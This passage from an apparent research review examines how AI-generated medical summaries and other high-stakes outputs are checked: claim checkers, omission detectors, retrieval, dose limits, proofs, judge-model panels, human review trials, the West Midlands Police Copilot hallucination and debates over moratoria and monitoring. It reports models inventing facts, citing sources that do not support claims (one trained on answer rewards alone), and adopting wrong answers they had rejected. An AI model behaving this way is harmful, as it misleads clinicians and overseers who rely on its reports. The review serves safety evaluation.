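VeriFact checks whether the record supports what a summary says, but not whether the summary omits anything in the record. On summaries written by a language model, its best version matched the clinicians' majority verdict on 92.7% of sentences. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7%, and Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. The comparison favours the software, though, because a majority verdict is more consistent than one person's, and so easier to match. Agreement is also easy when most claims are true. On sentences that at least one clinician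 had marked as unsupported, the clinicians agreed only 31% of the time, although that figure excludes every sentence they all accepted.

Each step can introduce errors. The model that splits text into claims took a sentence listing several tests and findings and produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes. Accuracy depended most on how many facts the software retrieved, and it was still improving at 50 facts.

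The record can also be wrong. An old allergy entry would count as support for "Drug allergy: amoxicillin" even if a later test had ruled the allergy out. Hintsanen's filter failed in much the same way when sources conflicted.

### Finding what is missing

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that giving a language model the source and the summary and asking whether anything is missing hardly works as a way to find omissions. They made 500 pairs of consultation notes, each with an accurate note and a copy containing one error, and tried eight ways of having a model judge them. The judges ranked the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and chance would give 50%.

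In practice, a judge model is given only one note, and none of the eight designs could distinguish notes with omissions from complete ones well enough to be useful. Telling the judge to look for missing information, asking it eight times, or having software rewrite its instructions mostly made it more or less likely to flag every note, complete or not. The researchers attribute this to omissions leaving no text for the model to examine.

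Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better. A program that did this flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that set out the same procedure, with more room for the model to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Even the better method therefore missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. Both did badly when the note mentioned the missing fact again under another heading. The eight simpler designs had no room to reason, so the comparison partly reflects computing effort. (Fox works at Composo, which uses a judge model in its own evaluation service.)

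Checking for omissions also requires deciding which facts matter. One crude version looked for about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the accurate notes.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the records of 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes a physician's summary would reflect. To find omissions in a new summary, the software takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and uses a language model to check whether the summary covers each one. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.8. When GPT-5-mini rated importance instead of the trained model, the averages were 3.3 and 0.7.

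The check takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents, so a hospital could run it on every summary. Nobody knows what share of omissions it finds, because the clinicians did not search the full records for ones it missed. The check may also reproduce physicians' bad habits. If physicians often forgot to mention pending tests, the model would learn to treat those tests as unimportant.

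*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets a hospital choose how many errors it is willing to miss. The software uses documents whose errors are already known to set its thresholds so that the average risk stays below a chosen limit, in this case 15%. It caught 83% to 95% of unsupported sentences while flagging 8% to 24% of the sentences in each summary.

It also caught about 90% of omissions, but the reader had to check much more text. For one set of discharge summaries, it showed 236 of about 359 source sentences, so many that the reader might as well read the whole record. Still, in a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians found 60.3% of omissions with the tool and 50.4% without it, and took no longer with it. GPT-5 had labelled the errors used to set the thresholds, so the limit covers only what GPT-5 labels as an error.

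### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model information that its training could not include, such as last month's guideline, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's notes. It also lets the reader trace an answer to a source. But the search may find the wrong document, the model may misread the right one, and a citation may not support the sentence it accompanies.

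Retrieval systems often return the wrong documents. In Kim, Sohn and colleagues' (2025) *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, 18 medical experts examined how two models answered 200 medical questions with and without a standard retrieval system. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained information needed for the answer, and for 31% of questions none of the 16 passages did. Such systems look for text that resembles the question, which may not answer it. When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the system returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and one model used them in its answer.

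With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's responses that experts judged factual fell from 68% to 62%. Retrieval also caused omissions. When the search failed to find evidence for an essential fact, Llama-3.1-8B included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered the same questions without retrieval.

Retrieval can make newer models less accurate too. Standard retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on medical exam questions and 5 points on published case reports. The researchers then had the model reason about each question before searching, and filtered out irrelevant passages. That recovered most of the loss, but GPT-5.4 still did no better than it had without retrieval. Reasoning first can also misdirect the search. In one child's case, the model's initial reasoning pointed to parvovirus, so it searched for parvovirus and missed the evidence for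 ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

Tests based on exam questions and published cases suit a model that answers from memory, because they mostly cover established knowledge. They are a poor measure of how well a model answers questions about a particular patient, because no model can have memorised that patient's notes.

A better search would not have prevented the entry "Drug allergy: amoxicillin", since the model already had the right notes and misread them.

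GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used 400 mg but did not examine which dose was safe. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), GPT-5.5 classified 12% to 18% of claims from standard retrieval systems as either uncited or unsupported by their citations. The rate was 25.2% for Search-R1, which was trained with rewards for correct final answers but not for faithful use of sources.

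*When fluency outpaces provenance* suggests asking whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the intended use. A program can answer the first question by following the link. The second requires checking each claim against the source. This check matters because physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues often gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The answer to the third depends on the patient, since a guideline for adults may fully support a dose that would harm a child.

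### Limits, simulations and proofs

Software can make some checks without a language model. Suppose a hospital limits a children's antibiotic to 90 mg per kilogram of body weight a day (the figures are invented). A 20 kg child may have up to 1,800 mg a day. If a misplaced decimal point turns 500 mg three times a day into 5,000 mg, the total is 15,000 mg and the software blocks the order. But if the right dose was 250 mg three times a day, an order for 500 mg still passes, because the total of 1,500 mg is within the limit. And if someone enters the child's weight in pounds, as 44, when the software expects kilograms, the limit rises to 3,960 mg.

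*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) classifies quick checks by the errors they cannot detect. The answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, and its last digit must be 7 because 4 × 8 ends in 2 and adding 5 gives 7. Checking only the last digit rejects 138 but accepts 137. Similarly, a dose limit accepts every wrong dose below it. Other checks catch every wrong answer, such as substituting a proposed solution into a set of equations that has only one solution.

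A *simulation* calculates how a system would behave over time. Take a full 100-litre water heater with a 3-kilowatt element, and suppose that the inflow valve is stuck shut and nobody is using hot water. Heating a kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4,186 joules, so the temperature rises by

3,000 / (100 × 4,186) = 0.0072°C per second

If we ignore heat loss, the water goes from 60°C to 90°C in about 70 minutes. With the valve open and cold water flowing through, it heats more slowly or not at all. Simulating both cases would have shown that ChatGPT was wrong to claim, in Diemert and Weber's study, that the valve does not affect the water's temperature. But a simulation covers only the situations and physics included in it.

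A *formal proof* can cover every situation within a mathematical description of the system, and software can check each step of it. Suppose the heating element must be off whenever the water's true temperature T is 90°C or more. The controller knows only the thermometer's reading R. If the thermometer is never wrong by more than 2°C, it is enough to switch off whenever R is 88°C or more, because

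T ≥ 90 implies R ≥ T − 2 ≥ 88

The proof holds at every temperature, including those nobody would think to test, but it covers only what the engineers specified. If the thermometer comes loose and measures the air in the room, the assumption about its accuracy is false. If the switch sticks, the water keeps heating despite the controller's correct command. In both cases, the user gets scalded even though the proof is still valid.

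A language model can safely write such a proof, because the checking software rejects any invalid step. Letting the model write the specification is riskier. If its hazard analysis left out the loose thermometer, its specification probably will too, and a proof would then make the incomplete specification seem more trustworthy than it is.

These tools can only check output that someone can express as numbers, fixed fields, equations or code.

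| Output | What a tool can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Dose, unit, frequency and conflicts with recorded allergies | Whether the patient needs the drug and whether the record is right |
| Statement about a patient's readings | Whether it agrees with the readings and the set limits | Whether those limits suit the patient |
| Engineering calculation | Units, arithmetic and solutions to equations | Whether the equations describe the real system |
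| Control software | Whether the code always meets a stated requirement | Hazards that nobody specified |
| Medical summary | Doses, dates and test results | Most omissions, and whether "possible" has become "definite" |
| List of hazards | Whether every command has all its entries | Commands and hazards that nobody listed |

A fixed rule would have caught the summary that called a systolic blood pressure of 177 normal, because the alarm threshold was 140. It would be safer still if the program generated the blood pressure sentence directly from the readings and the language model wrote only the rest of the summary.

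Developers can also move some free text into fixed fields. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that searches medical notes for symptoms of early-onset bowel cancer. It produces seven standard records, with fields for the finding, the evidence and whether the finding concerns the patient or a relative. The component that standardises the records has no access to the notes, so it cannot add evidence of its own. The system checks the claims against the notes, then applies fixed rules to determine whether each one passes or goes back for revision. The rules are predictable, but they still depend on a model having read the notes correctly.

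### A second model as judge

Most of a medical summary won't fit into such fields, so claim checkers rely on a language model for the final judgment. A second model is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first model's, but they are often the same. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model judging another's answers marks a shared error as correct, so judges tended to overrate models weaker than themselves.

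Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A claim checker makes much the same decision. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or 2.2 votes. However many similar judges one added, the total could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

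The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. A doctor should therefore not treat unanimous approval by several models as proof. (Many of the items were ones on which people disagree, and "right" meant the majority view of 100 people, so the judges would probably do better on plainer medical statements.)

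Using a different kind of model may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised "decision models" and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Checking a language model's output against a dose limit or with a proof checker is more promising, because these checks miss errors for different reasons than a language model does.

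A correct verdict from a check helps only if a person or system acts on it. Kawada and Kellis tested what models do when a user or a tool suggests a wrong answer. The suggestion was most persuasive when it matched a mistake the model was already inclined to make. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer in 65.4% of trials when it was suggested, but adopted comparable wrong answers in only 6.4%. In arithmetic, wrong answers were also more persuasive when they seemed to come from a tool than from a user.

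Models often used answers they could recognise as wrong. Twelve models checked proposed solutions to logic problems in one task and received the same solutions as suggestions in another. They adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had correctly rejected. These were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the leading commercial systems may behave differently. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a model will correct its text when given a checker's verdict. Ordinary software can instead hold the text back until the flagged claim passes a new check or a person approves it.

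## Human review and the question of whether to use the tools at all

Most safeguards against plausible errors end with a person who approves the text. In October 2025, several people at West Midlands Police and Birmingham City Council handled a safety report mentioning a football match that never took place. Official inquiries have since traced how they missed the error.

### The match that never took place

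Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, the city's safety advisory group, a panel that the council convenes, decided on police advice that Maccabi's fans should not attend. After public criticism, the group arranged to reconsider the decision on 24 October and asked the police for a written report. The report listed Maccabi's most recent UK match as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

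Cooke (2026), then head of the police inspectorate, told the Home Secretary in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that there was no such match. Someone at the force told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The sentence named the competition and the exact date, so a fixture list would have disproved it.

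| Who could have caught it | What happened |
|---|---|
| The person who ran the search | The use of Copilot was apparently unauthorised, and the false result went into the report |
| The force's intelligence unit | Some of the report's material bypassed the unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing it |
| Senior officers | They apparently approved the report |
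| The safety advisory group | It did not challenge the police evidence enough, according to the parliamentary inquiry |

The group's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". But asking for this did not verify the information, and the group seems to have assumed that the police had checked it. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of the parliamentary inquiry, accepts that the group's members would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation.

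By December, MPs knew that the match was fictitious, but not where it came from. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping" and on 6 January that it came from a Google search. He first confirmed the use of Copilot in a letter dated 12 January. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, since nobody had told him about Copilot, although others in the force knew by 6 January.

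The false match cannot have caused the original ban, because the group decided on the ban a week before the report existed. AI may still have contributed. A police commander had sent the group a letter on 10 October about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and the committee found that some of the letter's questionable claims came from an AI search. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, but noted that the commanders would have had them in mind.

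People also made mistakes without AI. Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the written report, including a claim that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and Guildford later called the higher figure a "professional assumption". Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The process would probably have let through an invented match from any source.

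The IOPC (2026), the police conduct watchdog, is investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member, but has made no findings. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the inspectorate now wants members of safety advisory groups to declare their use of AI and always have a person verify the output. The declaration may matter more than it seems to, because several people had the chance to verify the report, and they would have known where to start if a note had marked the sentence that came from Copilot.

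### Warning signals

A reviewer who sees a label saying that text came from AI still doesn't know which part is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial by the group that ran the earlier experiment with planted errors, tested a more specific warning. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the advice for three of the cases.

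One warning was a general notice of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests. The other was specific to each case and showed physicians the average rating that three language models from different families gave the advice, both as a number and as a traffic light. A control group saw only the advice. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

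This is one of the few direct demonstrations that a change to the display improves review, but the interval is wide, so the true gain could be trivial or very large. Physicians saw both warnings together, so it is unclear from the trial which one helped. The overall score also combines two benefits, since a red light may help a physician reject bad advice and a green one may help a hesitant physician accept good advice.

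The traffic light may not work as well on errors that ChatGPT makes by itself. Other models may easily spot an error that researchers plant, because they are not necessarily inclined to make it themselves. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that with natural errors, models often agree on the same wrong answer. The traffic light would then be green on a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than no light. Errors are also much rarer in practice than three in six, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms. A trial with natural errors at a realistic rate would settle both points, but it would need far more cases.

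### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another way to protect a reviewer's judgment is to have them commit to an answer before the AI's appears. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this approach with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other first answered with ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted their answers into the AI, which gave its own view and summarised where the two agreed and disagreed.

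| | Score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Physician first, final answer | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Physician first, before seeing the AI | 75% | |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

Deciding first is mainly meant to help when the adviser is wrong. The trial was not designed to test that benefit, although its result looks like evidence against deciding first. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), well above the physicians' 75%, and the researchers planted no errors. When an adviser is that much better than the person deciding, deferring to it improves accuracy.

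Evidence on those cases is thinner. The Columbia researchers found that physicians deferred more when they saw an AI's suggestion before making up their own minds, which supports deciding first. But deciding first is far from complete protection, since the physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues all answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

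The physician's answers can also bias the AI's. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. A second opinion influenced in this way may simply repeat the physician's mistake. Sending the model the case without the physician's answers, and comparing the two sets of answers afterwards, removes this influence, as in Siddique's independent arrangement for hazard analysis.

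Deciding before seeing the AI's output took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance. Among participants who followed the instructions, it took 92 seconds longer, which was statistically significant. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, that would add between 19 and 31 minutes. But the hospital gets a record of what its doctors initially thought, and can later count how often the AI corrected or misled them.

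The procedure suits diagnosis better than summaries, since a doctor who writes a summary before reading the AI's saves no time. As a compromise, the doctor could note the allergies, current drugs and pending tests from the record before opening the AI's draft, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Some researchers would rather show the AI's advice only in selected cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which AI help did not improve performance on average, because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Its advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research, proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. This would save a great deal of work,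 but no clinician would read the cases where the AI could be confidently wrong, so the proposal depends on the AI being right nearly every time it is confident.

### What training alone achieves

The separate effect of training is unknown. Physicians in the warning-signal trial needed at least ten hours of instruction in using language models to take part, according to its registry entry, so the 7.6 points were in addition to any effect of training. The earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues had already shown that planted errors can mislead trained physicians, but neither trial had an untrained group for comparison. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that AI support brings greater benefits when physicians also receive training in AI, which is compatible with these results. Training may help people use good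 advice without making them much better at spotting bad advice.

Medical knowledge may protect people from automation bias more than knowledge of AI does. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, the odds of automation bias among more senior trainees were about a tenth of those among junior ones. The sample was small, and experience gave only partial protection in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. If the pattern holds, hospitals should be careful about assigning their most junior staff to check AI output.

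### The case for a moratorium

If human review is this unreliable, one response is to avoid using generative AI where an error could kill someone. Cummings argues that it should not help control or guide any weapon, even as an assistant, and says the same of safety-critical systems in general. The proposed moratorium would last until researchers can reliably predict hallucinations and developers have physical ranges for testing systems in realistic conditions.

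She argues that simple skills and fixed rules are enough to keep a drone level or within a set area, but deciding whether a building is a legitimate target takes judgment about facts that may be missing or deliberately misleading. People want AI to help with this uncertainty, but in her view a system that sometimes makes things up adds to it. Human supervisors cannot reliably correct for this, because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and start to follow the machine without question.

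She also compares development times. Military drones were researched and developed for 30 years before their first deployment in 1995, which gave engineers time to discover how the drones fail. Generative AI went from a founding research paper to a commercial product in about six years, with no military development.

Cummings acknowledges the strong objection that developers discover some failures only in real use. For example, nobody knew how often self-driving cars brake for objects that aren't there until companies put the cars on public roads. She answers that the test ranges would give a system some exposure to the real world without making the public bear the risk.

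### Does unpredictability justify a ban?

Some of Cummings's evidence that generative AI reasons badly is out of date. She cites studies in which GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12% of attempts and found a route in about 10%. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported gold-medal performance on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and agents that reliably completed some half-hour programming tasks. Models have improved a great deal since. The same report also describes capabilities as "jagged", because leading systems fail at some tasks that look easy. This unevenness matters more to the argument than the average level of performance, because a model can reason very well and still make mistakes without any sign of which answers are wrong.

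The argument from unpredictability is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Cummings draws. Engineers routinely use parts whose individual failures they cannot predict. They don't know which water heater's valve will stick, but they know roughly how often valves stick and what happens when they do, and they can add a cut-out switch that works regardless of the valve. Similarly, nobody would need to predict each of a model's errors if its error rate were known and an independent check caught the dangerous ones.

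A language model's error rate is less stable than a valve's. It can change with the instructions, the quality of the notes and each new version, and reviewers may not notice when the model fails. Cummings's request is more reasonable than it first appears, because she wants to know which conditions make errors more likely, not to have every error forecast. She suggests, for example, that if shadows caused self-driving cars to misperceive objects in tunnels, brighter headlights could remove the shadows. Researchers have found some such conditions for language models, including rare facts, contradictory sources and questions that the supplied text does not answer. But the list is incomplete, and it does not explain errors like the false allergy entry, where the notes were clear.

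Because her definition of "safety-critical" includes indirect harm, the moratorium would cover hospital summaries as well as missiles. A pharmacist may catch a wrong allergy entry in a summary months later, but nobody can undo a missile strike. A ban also has drawbacks, since clinicians in the Nairobi trial made fewer errors with an AI assistant than without it. The case for a moratorium is therefore strongest where action is fast and irreversible, and much weaker where people have time to check and already make many mistakes without AI.

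### A monitored system around the tool

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York takes a more gradual approach. Alexander argues that how much care an organisation takes should depend on what could go wrong.

| Use | Cummings | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing stock photographs | No objection to benign supporting tasks | Little oversight needed |
| Summarising medical results | Not until hallucinations are predictable | Only with safeguards and monitoring around the tool |
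| Controlling medical treatment or a car | Not until hallucinations are predictable | Only after research, shared standards and specialised safety analysis |

They nearly agree on the last row. Alexander says the road to direct control "will be, and should be, long". They disagree mainly about the middle row, which includes most of the medical uses in this report.

For such uses, Alexander wants organisations to foresee likely failures, assess their effects, take steps to prevent or catch them, and monitor whether those steps work. He warns that this may be more like building custom software than using an off-the-shelf program. A use that worked well as a prototype may prove unviable, in which case the organisation should abandon it.

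Monitoring has to be able to find plausible errors. Counting complaints will miss most of them, because doctors seldom learn that an entry was false. The hospital has to look for errors itself, for instance by having someone compare a random sample of summaries with the full notes each month. If a monthly sample of 300 contains no dangerous errors, the rule of 3 gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 summaries with no dangerous errors, or ten months of such samples.

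Before staff depend on a tool, it also helps to decide what result would end its use. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", a document that links the evidence for a system's claims to the uses it permits. If the evidence fails, the organisation might narrow the permitted use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions it has already made. Hospitals could easily overlook the last of these, but if a program turns out to invent allergies, switching it off leaves the false entries in the records.

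Some organisations have stopped using AI for certain tasks. West Midlands Police has barred it from similar intelligence work, and IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reports that police in England and Wales paused its use in court statements because of concerns about accuracy. But the Copilot search was apparently unauthorised, so a ban needs monitoring too.

### The Minab school strike

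The most serious recent case in which people have blamed AI does little to decide between these positions. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

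Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time, but that does not show that Claude was involved with this target. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. An outdated database entry could have led to the same strike without any generated text.

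The pace matters whatever the cause. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Many people may have worked in parallel, and some targets may have been prepared long before, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a decision. Investigators would need to find out how long each reviewer had and what they could see before anyone could call the human approval a meaningful check.

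### What the rules require of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much, since the radiologists who rated supposed AI advice as poorer followed it anyway. The article sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

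Under American law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but some decision-support software for health professionals is exempt. One condition, which the FDA explains in its guidance, is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The experiment by Chanda and colleagues suggests that the ability to review the basis is a weak safeguard by itself, since physicians who could read the cited passages still accepted some wrong answers.

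Both sets of rules describe what a reviewer must be able to do, but neither requires a hospital to measure how well its reviewers do it. A hospital could measure this by planting known errors in a test set, as Qazi and colleagues did.

### Reporting incidents

Hospitals can find shared faults only if someone collects their reports. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices. These duties do not cover exempt decision-support software, because it is not legally a device.

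Voluntary schemes can fill part of the gap. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Health care providers can now use it to report risks as well as injuries. Reporting risks is valuable for plausible errors because a false allergy entry that a pharmacist catches in time may have the same cause as one that kills a patient at another hospital.

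Like the published case reports, these reports cannot show how often errors happen, and they omit any error that nobody noticed or connected with AI. West Midlands Police took 81 days from the date of its report to confirm to MPs that the invented match came from Copilot, even though inspectors and journalists were asking. A hospital trying to explain an injury a year later will have less evidence unless it has kept the original output, the model version, the source notes and a record of the reviewer's changes.
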